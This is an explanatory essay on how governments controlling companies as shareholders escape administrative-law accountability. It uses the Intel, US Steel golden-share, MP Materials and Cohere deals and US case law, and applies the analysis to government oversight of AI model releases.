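# Accountability when governments control companies as shareholders instead of regulating them, and what it means for AI safety

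## What changes when a government acts as a shareholder instead of a regulator?

A government can change how a private company behaves in two broad ways, by regulating it or by acting as an owner. To regulate, an agency uses power granted by the legislature to issue a rule, and every company the rule covers must comply or face a penalty. To act as an owner, the government buys shares in the company or obtains special rights over it, then votes, picks directors or blocks decisions much as a private investor would. The company may end up doing the same thing in both cases, but different laws govern the government's decision. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies act, requires a regulator to publish its plans, explain them and defend them in court. Company law, which governs shareholders, deals mostly with fairness among the people who have money in the company and gives the wider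 public little role.

State ownership is an old practice, but by late 2026 it has reached AI. The United States has taken or announced stakes in 41 companies, according to *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy, though 22 of those deals had only been announced. In October 2026 Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). There are also proposals for public stakes in the largest American AI developers. A government that owns part of such a firm could influence how it handles dangerous capabilities, so it would matter a good deal who oversees the government's use of that influence.

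### Shares, votes, boards and vetoes

Someone who holds a tenth of a company's shares owns a tenth of the company, and common shares typically carry one vote each. But companies can also issue shares with many votes or none, so the amount a government invests is only a rough guide to the power it gets.

Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors. They may also vote on other significant matters, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Those other proposals normally pass with a majority of the shares voting or present at the meeting, so a government with 10 per cent loses whenever the other owners unite against it. A controlling shareholder has enough votes or influence to decide what the company does. The other owners, whom it can outvote, are minority shareholders.

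In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Shareholders must approve some major transactions, but most business decisions belong to the directors, ordinarily including whether to release a new product. Even a government with a large block of shares would therefore usually have no vote on a release. Putting its own people on the board gives it more influence, but they owe the same fiduciary duties as other directors, which the State of Delaware, in *The Delaware Way*, describes as duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. A government-chosen director who votes to delay a profitable product for the sake of public safety should be able to defend the delay as good for the company, though Delaware courts defer heavily to directors who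 act loyally and carefully.

A veto is a right to block a named decision. Delaware law allows one because a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can limit the board's authority. A government can hold a veto through a golden share, a special share that carries the veto however little of the capital it represents, or through a shareholder agreement, a private contract that sets out votes, board seats, vetoes and information rights. The US government has had a golden share in US Steel since 2025. CBS News reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the share lets the government veto some corporate decisions. A veto cannot directly start anything, but its holder can refuse consent until the company does what the holder wants.

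Governments also have powers outside the company that other investors lack. Ely Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, wrote about nine months into President Trump's second term that Washington held small stakes but had significant leverage over corporate decisions. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes the government using tariffs and export controls to influence particular firms. A pension fund with the same 10 per cent stake has no such tools, so counting votes can badly understate a state shareholder's influence.

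### What a regulator owes the public

A regulator must normally give public notice, state its reasons, provide access to documents and submit to court review. Legal systems impose these duties in different ways. American law is a convenient model because much of it on this subject is in one short statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), now part of the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*.

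**Public notice.** An agency that plans a rule must generally publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency must then let interested people submit data, views and arguments, a procedure known as notice and comment. The APA sets no length for the comment period, but the executive order on regulatory review recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme. The final rule normally can't take effect until 30 days after the agency publishes it.

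**Stated reasons.** By statute, an agency must give only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In practice, agencies go well beyond this. *Rulemaking*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes a preamble in which the agency explains the rule and responds to every significant issue that commenters raised, so it cannot simply ignore objections.

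**Access to documents.** Freedom-of-information laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, let anyone request documents that public bodies hold, subject to listed exemptions. Congress went further in 1976 with the Government in the Sunshine Act, which covers open agency meetings and declares that the public is entitled to "the fullest practicable information" about how the federal government makes decisions.

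**Review by a court.** People harmed by a final agency decision can generally ask a court to review it. Under the APA, the court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", that exceeds the agency's legal powers, or that skipped a required procedure. The judge uses the record the agency had before it to decide whether the agency acted lawfully and gave a rational account of its choice, not whether the rule is the best one available. The court can also suspend a rule while the case runs and order an agency to take a step it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

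These duties depend on each other. A judge can test only the reasons an agency has given, and needs a record to test them against. People can't sue over a decision they don't know about, so without notice the right to sue loses much of its value, even where the law still grants it.

None of these duties is absolute. An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as when delay would harm the public interest, but it must publish that finding with brief reasons. The rule-making section also excludes some subjects entirely, including military and foreign affairs and matters relating to public property or contracts. The exclusion for public property and contracts is clearly relevant to a government that holds shares, but how far it reaches is a separate legal question.

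### What counts as accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountable" can mean little more than "well run", and an observer can check whether it is met. Consequences include fines, loss of office, a veto and bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose a problem, after which parliament puts pressure on the minister. But Bovens argues that some consequence must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor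 is merely providing information.

His definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Consultation doesn't qualify either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability in his sense examines past conduct. A comment period on its own would therefore count as participation. It becomes part of an accountability relationship when the agency must answer the comments and a court can examine the answers.

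Bovens also separates control, which is having power over someone, from accountability, which is having to explain oneself, and this distinction matters most for state ownership. The Canadian announcement promises staged payments and regular reporting that will "hold the company accountable to deliver benefits to Canadians". In Bovens's terms, Cohere is the actor and the government is the forum. That may work well, but it leaves open who can question the government about how it uses its position. An ownership stake can make a company more answerable to officials without making the officials answerable to anyone else.

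State shareholding can also worsen a practical difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When a decision passes through several people and bodies, outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it, and state shareholding tends to involve more of them. Canada, for example, negotiated its Cohere stake through a Crown corporation, a state-owned company that manages government assets (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*). Someone with a complaint about how such a stake is used might reasonably look to the minister, the state-owned company or the directors, and each could say the others were responsible.

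Bovens's definition and the regulator's four duties together give four tests for any ownership decision. An ownership decision is anything a government does as a shareholder: buying or selling shares, voting, appointing directors or using a veto.

- **Who is told?** Which people outside the government and the company learn of the decision, and do they learn in time to object?
- **Who gets reasons?** Must the government justify the decision to anyone, and must it deal with the arguments against it?
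- **Who can see the record?** Can outsiders obtain the documents behind the decision, including advice that pointed the other way?
- **Who can challenge?** Can anyone take the decision to a body that can question the government, judge what it did, and reverse the decision or attach some cost to it?

The word "who" in each test is deliberate, because reasons given only to the company's lawyers have some value but do not serve the same purpose as published reasons.

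### One model, two routes

Suppose a government wants an AI developer to hold back a new model until it passes a safety test, such as one that measures how much the model helps people plan cyberattacks. The government has both a regulator with the necessary legal powers and a golden share in the developer that covers model releases.

If the government uses the regulator, American procedure would work roughly like this. The agency publishes a draft rule that sets out the test, and developers, security researchers and anyone else can object that the test is too weak, too costly or badly designed. The agency answers the significant objections and issues the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. With a 60-day comment period, the process takes at least 90 days, plus time for drafting and analysis. A developer can then challenge the rule in court. If the danger is immediate, the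 agency can invoke good cause and act at once, but it must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. The rule covers every developer it describes.

A government with a golden share can block a model's release by having an official tell the board that it does not consent, which could take an afternoon. The agreement behind the share may require the government to give the company reasons. Securities law may also require a listed company to disclose the refusal if it matters enough to investors. Otherwise, only the people involved may know about it. The veto binds only one company, so a rival can release an equally capable model the next day.

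A veto that the government does not use is even harder to see. If the model does badly on the test, officials might still let the release go ahead, perhaps because a delay would lower the value of the state's own shares, and there would be no action to announce. Any interested person has a right to petition a regulator for a rule, and a court can sometimes compel the regulator to take a step that the law requires. Ordinary company law gives outsiders no comparable right to ask a shareholder to use its veto. When the government does block a release, its message to the board might be the same whether it wants to protect the public or punish a company whose chief executive has criticised it.

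A government acting as owner still has to answer to others. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that public bodies face (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), and losing one leaves the others in place. Legislators can question a minister about a veto as easily as about a rule, and Democrats in the US House and Senate have already asked for documents on several of the federal stakes, according to CBS News. Auditors can examine what the state paid and received. Other shareholders may be able to sue. Bovens also warns that too many overlapping checks make public bodies worse at their work, so the absence of one procedure is not automatically a defect.

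However, the remaining checks may not cover the same question as the missing one. A minority shareholder who sues over a blocked release will want to know whether the government harmed the company, and an auditor will usually care whether the public got value for its money. Neither has much reason to ask whether the safety test was any good, which is the first thing a security researcher would have raised in a comment period.

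## What powers does a government get when it buys into a company?

The powers a government gets when it buys into a company depend mostly on the contract, and they differed greatly in three American deals from the summer of 2025. In June, the US government took a single share in US Steel that has no value as an investment but lets it veto plant closures. In July, the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed the price of the company's output in the same deal. In August, the government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and promised to vote as Intel's board recommends in almost all cases.

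### Intel: 9.9 per cent and a promise about voting

The Intel stake began as a subsidy. Congress funded the CHIPS Act in 2022 to bring chip factories to the United States, and the Commerce Department awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under it, to be paid as the company met project milestones. By mid-2025 Intel had delayed its Ohio plant and was planning layoffs elsewhere, and it may no longer have been able to meet its commitments, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The government could have tried to claw money back, but it turned the unpaid grants into shares instead.

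According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the securities regulator dated August 22, the government agreed to pay Intel about $8.87 billion it had already promised the company, and to receive up to 433.3 million shares in return, or $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion was left over from the CHIPS grants and was paid when the deal closed on August 27. The other $3.2 billion comes from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme to make chips for the military, and will be paid on that programme's terms. The matching 158.7 million shares are held in escrow until the money arrives. If some of it never does, for any reason, the government still receives half of the remaining shares for nothing. Intel warned its existing shareholders that issuing shares below the market price would dilute their holdings.

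The government holds common stock, which would normally let it vote as it liked, but the contract takes most of that freedom away. Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and for every proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. It may vote freely in three situations:

- the vote concerns conduct by Intel that would violate the deal;
- a proposal seeks to end Intel's relationship with the US government, or would seriously damage it;
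- a proposal would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

Commerce also doesn't have to cast a vote that would break the law. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the loosest of these terms. It plainly covers a proposal to cancel the deal, and it might cover a merger that officials thought bad for the government. Much would depend on who decides whether the exception applies, which Intel's summary of the contract doesn't specify.

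A government's promise to vote with the board makes it harder for other shareholders to overrule the directors. If the government votes 9.9 per cent of the shares with the board and every other share votes too, passing a proposal the board opposes takes about 55.5 per cent of the remaining shares instead of just over half. Intel acknowledged that the arrangement reduces other stockholders' influence. The promise is also weaker than one between private investors, because the Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later federal law, and Intel warned that enforcing a contract against a government is uncertain.

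Investors of this size often ask to appoint a director, or an observer who attends board meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. The government got neither, and Intel (2025) described the stake in its press release as passive, with no board representation and no governance or information rights.

The government does have a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. It covers another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, about 5 per cent of the company, and lasts five years. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures the chips, falls below 51 per cent. If Intel's shares stood at $60 when that happened, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $14.4 billion, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant doesn't let the government veto a sale of the foundry, but it gives Intel's directors a strong reason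 to avoid one.

Shareholders can also sell their shares, but the contract limits this power too. Commerce could not transfer its securities for the first year, which ended in August 2026. It may now sell only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks spread the shares among many investors, so it can't sell the whole block to a buyer of its choosing. Within two weeks of the closing, Intel (2025) registered the government's holding for possible resale.

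In return for the shares, Commerce gave up most of the conditions in the original grant agreement, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27. Intel no longer has to reach milestones to be eligible for the money, share its projects' cash flow above set thresholds, or follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires. A few limits remain, including limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on using the money for dividends or share buybacks.

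The exchange has done very well as an investment so far. The stake was recently worth roughly $41 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. But the government appears to have lost influence over what Intel builds. Commerce could previously withhold money if Intel missed milestones, and it traded that power for votes it must cast with the board. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since Intel might have missed the milestones anyway, and Lawfare acknowledges that the company may have privately committed to keep building.

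### US Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

The government's golden share in US Steel came out of a takeover review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks and can negotiate conditions. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, but in June 2025 President Trump allowed the purchase, worth nearly $15 billion, after the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. The full agreement remains confidential, but US Steel's public corporate charter sets out the terms of the golden share.

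The government can't sell the share and earns nothing from it, according to the law firm Cravath. Its value lies in the decisions that US Steel cannot take without written consent. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) and S&P Global (2025) both describe them from the companies' filings:

- cutting the investment that Nippon promised, nearly $11 billion by 2028;
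- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters;
- closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035, with exceptions for temporary idling and acts of God;
- moving production or jobs out of the United States;
- buying competing American businesses;
- making material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, with some exceptions.

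Under US Steel's charter, any action taken without the required consent is void from the outset, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. That is stronger than an ordinary contract term, which a company can sometimes choose to break and pay damages.

The charter gives the right of consent to "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told Associated Press that the share belongs "to whoever the president is", which is hard to reconcile with that wording. Trump said, "We have a golden share, which I control" (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*). Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the president's personal role might matter little,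 since the departments answer to him anyway. That role still changes who has to sign, and it removes the departments' formal part in the decision while Trump is in office.

The share also carries the right to appoint one director. Trump (2025) used it in his *Letter of November 20, 2025* to appoint David Shapiro, chief counsel of a Commerce Department investment office. He also named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, as his designee for consents. The companies had described the board seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro is not independent of the government. He is a federal employee, and by default he keeps the seat for as long as he remains one.

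The first known use of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive, Dave Burritt, by phone that he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Fortune (2025). On television, Lutnick called the plan to pay workers at an idle plant "nonsense". On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would keep sending steel slabs to Granite City "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

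Many accounts call this a veto, but according to the *Journal*, a threat over the telephone was enough. The charter makes that easy because it requires written consent for a closure. Officials can block one by doing nothing, and they never have to put a refusal or a reason in writing. Whether a court could review such a refusal is a separate question.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, defends the flexibility of the golden share. An ordinary CFIUS agreement sets fixed restrictions, while a golden share lets the company argue later that a particular closure makes sense. The golden share's terms are also less unusual than they look. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that CFIUS agreements often contain similar ones, and the committee's 2023 report includes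 a government-approved director among its measures. The comment is right that a veto is more flexible than a fixed term, but it leaves US Steel guessing what one official will accept, whereas a fixed term applies in the same way whoever is in office.

Trump also has a power that does not depend on the share. The order that cleared the merger, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Trump, 2025), reserves his authority to issue further orders to the companies whenever he judges that national security requires them.

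### MP Materials: the shareholder as customer

In July 2025, the Defense Department made a deal with MP Materials that combined an equity stake with a supply contract. The department agreed to buy $400 million of a new class of preferred stock, convertible into common stock at $30.03 a share (MP Materials (2025)). Preferred stockholders are usually paid before common stockholders, and their shares can carry special terms. The department also received a ten-year warrant to buy common stock at the same price. If it converted the preferred stock and used the warrant, it would hold about 15 per cent of the company.

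The commercial terms probably matter more. Mike Mason, Alexis Sainz and two colleagues at the law firm Hogan Lovells set them out in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*. For ten years the department guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare earth product, reportedly twice the Chinese market price when the parties signed. If the market price rises above that, the government takes 30 per cent of the excess. The department also commits to ensuring that every magnet made at MP's planned new factory is sold. It lent the company $150 million on easy terms as well.

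MP accepted restrictions in exchange. It needs the department's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board and to enter certain share or asset transactions. It must also oppose any non-US citizen whom a shareholder nominates to the board, end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners.

None of this gives the department a general right to direct the business, but it hardly needs one when the company's revenue depends on the department's guarantee. An official who wanted MP to change course could raise the matter as shareholder, lender or guarantor, and the company might not be able to tell which. The government also depends on MP, because it wants the magnets and would damage its own supply and investment if it let the company fail.

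### Who manages the portfolio

According to Mint, the US government has announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants since the start of Trump's second term, worth about $30 billion in total by the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate. The Cato Institute counts 41. At least 16 of the deals are in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 are in semiconductors, and nine are with quantum-computing companies. The Intel stake is by far the largest of the semiconductor deals. Its value has fallen from a peak of about $61 billion to $41 billion recently, which is still more than the estimated cost of the whole portfolio.

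No single office runs these holdings. Commerce holds the Intel shares, Defense holds the MP stake, and the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that invests abroad, has its own projects. The US Steel veto belongs to the president and his designee. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations described this as "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". He was thinking mainly of returns and strategy, but the split also worsens the problem of many hands.

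### The dispute over legal authority

The administration has not published a detailed legal basis for its stakes. Lawfare reconstructs a likely basis for each deal, and each would rely on broad wording in a law that does not mention buying shares.

For Intel, the CHIPS Act allows "financial assistance" to chipmakers, and the law that funded the act lets the Commerce Department make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. For MP Materials, the legal authority is Title III of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president support "the development of production capabilities" "without regard to the limitations of existing law", apart from limits on spending. For US Steel, section 721 of the same act lets CFIUS negotiate and enforce "any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk.

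Critics can answer that Congress authorises share purchases explicitly when it wants them, as it did for the DFC in 2018, and then only for minority stakes. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to require Commerce to take warrants or equity from companies that received CHIPS grants, but the Senate never adopted it. The Biden administration then ran the programme through grants and loans, partly because Congress seemed to intend that. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine may also help the critics. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive takes decisions of vast economic or political significance, and on the critics' view none of the three laws is clear enough.

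Defenders of the deals can reply that these laws do not forbid equity either. The amendment would have made equity compulsory, so declining to adopt it did not ban equity. The companies also agreed to the deals, although some may have done so under pressure, whereas President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without their owners' consent and lost at the Supreme Court. *Lawfare* finds the government's reading broad but plausible, but argues that the Intel deal goes against the spirit of the CHIPS Act, because Congress meant the money to pay for factories and Commerce released Intel from much of its duty to build them.

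The golden share seems to have the strongest legal basis of the three, since Congress expressly authorized CFIUS to set conditions. The Intel purchase looks the weakest, because it depends on treating an investment as assistance. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may also limit what agencies can acquire, mainly where they take control.

The companies have not treated the legality of these deals as settled. Intel told investors that any branch of government could later find all or part of its deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". MP Materials warned in a filing (MP Materials, 2025) of an "unconventional use" of the Defense Production Act, a phrase that Mason and colleagues quote.

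Courts may take a long time to settle whether such purchases are legal, because a company that agreed to sell shares to the government has little reason to challenge the sale. *Lawfare* suggests that a diluted shareholder, a competitor or a company that lost a grant after refusing to hand over equity might sue, but would face procedural hurdles. An Intel shareholder has already gone to court. Congress could act sooner by barring agencies from spending appropriated money on shares without specific authority, or by passing a general law on when the government may take equity and how it should govern its holdings.

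## Do administrative procedure rules bind the government as owner?

In the United States, administrative procedure rules mostly do not bind the government as owner. The departments that hold shares are agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted matters relating to public property and contracts from notice and comment, and the Supreme Court has held that the Act does not cover the president. If the government controls a company tightly enough, the company counts as part of the government, and people can assert constitutional rights such as free speech against it. A 10 per cent stake is far too little for that under American law, and even a company that qualifies does not have to follow notice and comment. German and Indian courts apply constitutional duties to more companies.

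### What the Act covers

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", with a list of exceptions. The exceptions include Congress, the courts and military authority in the field, but not authorities that hold shares. The Commerce and Defense departments are therefore agencies when they act as shareholders in Intel and MP Materials, just as they are when they regulate.

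The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and comment only for rules. Most other final agency decisions are orders. The Act defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that sets out law or policy, so a statement about a single company can be a rule. The definition also includes approving "corporate or financial structures" for the future. A lawyer could argue that a standing agreement giving officials a say over one company's factories is a rule for that company. A single purchase of shares, or a vote at one annual meeting, is much harder to describe as a rule because it prescribes nothing for the future.

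Even when an agency makes a rule for one company, the public might not see the proposal. Under the National Archives' text of section 553, which covers rule-making, an agency need not publish a proposed rule if it names everyone subject to the rule and notifies them personally.

A golden share might fit the Act's definition of a licence better than its definition of a rule. A licence includes an agency "approval" or "other form of permission", and US Steel needs written consent before it can close a plant. Agency action also includes a "failure to act", which could cover officials leaving the company's request unanswered. If a court accepted this reading, US Steel would gain a modest benefit, because another section of the Act generally requires an agency that denies a written request in a proceeding to briefly explain why. Opponents could reply that the power comes from a corporate charter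 and that a private investor could negotiate the same power. The argument is untested, and it works only if an agency holds the veto.

### The exemption for property and contracts

Even if an ownership decision counted as a rule, it would face the exclusion in section 553(a)(2), which covers agencies' internal management and staffing and anything that relates to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". The exclusion applies to all of section 553, so it removes more than the duties of notice and comment. The government also need not publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose or wait 30 days before the rule takes effect, and outsiders lose the right under that section to petition for a rule.

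The best early guide to these words is the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), written a year after Congress passed the Act. The manual explains that Congress meant the exclusion to cover the government's "proprietary" functions, meaning roughly what it does as an owner or a party to a bargain. It says public property includes any real or personal property that the United States or one of its agencies owns. Its examples are public land, government ships and the property of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that produces electricity. None of these examples involves shares, but shares are personal property, so the description covers them.

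Congress also knew about government shareholding when it wrote the exemption. By the mid-1930s, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, owned stakes in about half the nation's banks, according to Lawfare. The Manual lists the agency's loans as an example of an exempt subject.

All three 2025 deals fall within these words. Intel's shares are public property, its shareholder agreement is a contract, and the money came from grants. MP Materials received a loan and a price guarantee. The US Steel golden share rests on a national security agreement, which is also a contract. For that deal, the government could also invoke a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. On the Manual's fairly narrow reading, the foreign affairs part of that exemption covers matters where public procedure would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences",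 which would be hard to show for a steel plant in Illinois.

The property and contracts exemption also has limits. In *Humana of South Carolina v. Califano* (1978), a federal appeals court held that it applies only where one of the listed subjects is "clearly and directly" involved, so an agency cannot skip notice and comment just because a rule affects someone with a government contract. But this limit may not help much when the government acts through its own shareholder agreements. The Manual treats "all rules relating to public contracts" as exempt, including the minimum wages that the Labor Department sets for federal construction work. Those wage decisions are effectively regulation, but the government imposes them as contract terms. A department that wrote the same safety conditions into all its shareholder agreements could similarly claim the exemption.

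Congress can require notice and comment for a particular programme even where the APA does not. *Related Ruling*, a document from a federal court in California, describes a successful challenge to a 2026 housing grant notice. The APA alone would have exempted the grants, but the programme's own statute required notice and comment before the housing department could add new kinds of homelessness projects to its funding priorities, and the department had skipped that step. Congress could attach the same condition to share purchases.

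### A waiver that lasted until 2025

Agencies can also give up the exemption voluntarily. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has "consistently urged" them to use notice and comment for most kinds of exempt rule, according to ACUS's *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements*. The health department gave up the exemption in 1971 with the Richardson Waiver, a policy named after its secretary at the time, Elliot Richardson. The department promised to take public comment on rules about property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, and to use the good-cause exception "sparingly". In 1982 it proposed to turn the policy into a formal rule but never did.

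On March 3, 2025, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew the waiver with immediate effect. In HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), he argued that the waiver contradicted the text of the APA, imposed costs and made the department slower to adapt. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Cuts Public Comment Requirement for Some Agency Functions* (2025) described the change as a break with 50 years of practice.

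The argument from the text is weak. The exemption removes an agency's duty to consult people but doesn't forbid it to do so, and Kennedy's statement leaves the department's offices free to consult. He also relied on a Supreme Court case, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), which limits the procedures courts can impose on agencies but not those agencies can choose for themselves. The complaint about delay is more reasonable, since comment periods do take time.

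The department must still use notice and comment on subjects that are not exempt. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled for 19 states and the District of Columbia in a case about a declaration Kennedy had issued. According to Ropes & Gray's *Federal Judge Issues Decision Thwarting the Trump Administration's Efforts* (2026), the judge found that the declaration set a binding standard of medical care without the required notice and comment.

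The health department holds none of the Intel, MP Materials or US Steel rights, so the end of its waiver has little direct effect on state shareholding. But it is a reason not to rely on departments to consult the public voluntarily about how they use their shares, because a secretary ended this 54-year-old promise with a one-page statement and no comment period.

### Why the president is outside the Act

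The APA's definition of an agency neither expressly includes nor expressly excludes the president. The Supreme Court decided whether the Act covers him in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). After the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states, and Massachusetts lost a House seat as a result. The state sued under the APA. The Court held that the department's figures had no direct effect until the president sent his own report to Congress, so the final decision was his. It also held that the president is not an agency. Out of respect for his constitutional position, the Court would not read the Act to cover him unless Congress expressly said so.

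*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) applied the same reasoning to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The defence secretary and an independent commission had recommended the closure, but the president had to approve the whole list of bases, so there was no final agency decision to challenge. The justices also held that courts cannot review how the president uses discretion that Congress has given him. Under these two cases, a decision can stay outside the Act even if officials do all the work on it, as long as the president has real power to make the final choice.

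US Steel's charter names Trump personally, so when he refuses to let a plant close, no agency has acted under the Administrative Procedure Act. Once he leaves office and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the veto, using it will count as agency action, although the Act's exemption for contracts will probably still remove the notice-and-comment requirement.

It is less clear whether administrative procedure rules bind Trump's designee, an under secretary of commerce. Federal trial courts have disagreed about whether officials who exercise power delegated by the president count as an agency, notably in cases about permits for cross-border pipelines. The Constitution binds the president either way, but it is unclear whether anyone could get a claim about a golden share before a judge.

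### When the company is part of the government

The law that governs the owner barely covers what the company may do to its customers, workers or critics. A private company can refuse to carry a political message because of the opinion it expresses, but a government body usually can't. Governments could avoid many constitutional limits if moving an activity into a company were enough to do so, and by the 1940s the United States had moved many activities into companies.

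In 1945 federal auditors listed 58 government corporations with $29.6 billion in assets. Some had no clear legal basis. The Treasury secretary had set up one, the Defense Homes Corporation, under Maryland law with emergency funds. Justice Antonin Scalia recounts this history in the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), writing that these companies "had gotten out of hand, in both their number and their lack of accountability".

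Congress responded with the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. It required the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to audit the companies it named, including some that the government owned only in part. Wholly owned companies also had to submit budgets, which went to Congress with the president's own. Companies formed under state law had to close unless Congress reincorporated them, and agencies needed specific authority from Congress to create new ones. These rules make government companies answer to Congress and its auditors, but they don't give the public a chance to comment.

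Under the Act, an agency may still "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Lawfare reports that executive branch lawyers in the 1990s read this as a possible bar on buying equity, especially controlling stakes, while the one court to consider the Act's scope seemed more lenient. The Intel purchase probably complies with the rule on either reading, because the government does not control Intel and can argue that it did not buy the shares to make Intel act as an agency. A majority stake in a company that the government then used to carry out public policy would be harder to defend. Even then, officials might invoke the Defense Production Act's broad waiver of other laws, on which the MP Materials deal probably rests.

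From 1962 Congress instead sponsored companies that it declared not to be part of the government. The 1970 law that created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, provided that it would not be "an agency or establishment of the United States Government". A lawsuit by Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, tested that provision. In 1992 he signed a contract to show a display on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak, which had the right to approve the content, rejected the display because it was political. Lebron claimed that this violated his right to free speech.

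The Supreme Court sided with him 8–1. Scalia's opinion holds that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law, does so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met all three conditions, including the last, since the president directly appointed six of its nine directors. Scalia argued that a government must not escape its constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form". Otherwise, he wrote, Louisiana could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned Amtrak.

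Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, mainly because Lebron had told the lower courts that Amtrak was not a government body. She also considered the rejection of the billboard an ordinary business decision, since an Amtrak vice-president had made it under a policy inherited from the private Pennsylvania Railroad, and the directors appointed by the U.S. president had not told him to do it.

The ruling gave Lebron constitutional rights against Amtrak without making Amtrak follow administrative procedure. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), Congress's label for Amtrak is decisive for matters within Congress's control, such as whether the APA applies, but does not determine which constitutional rights people have. Congress can therefore create a company, keep permanent control of its board,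 and exempt it from notice and comment with one sentence in its founding law.

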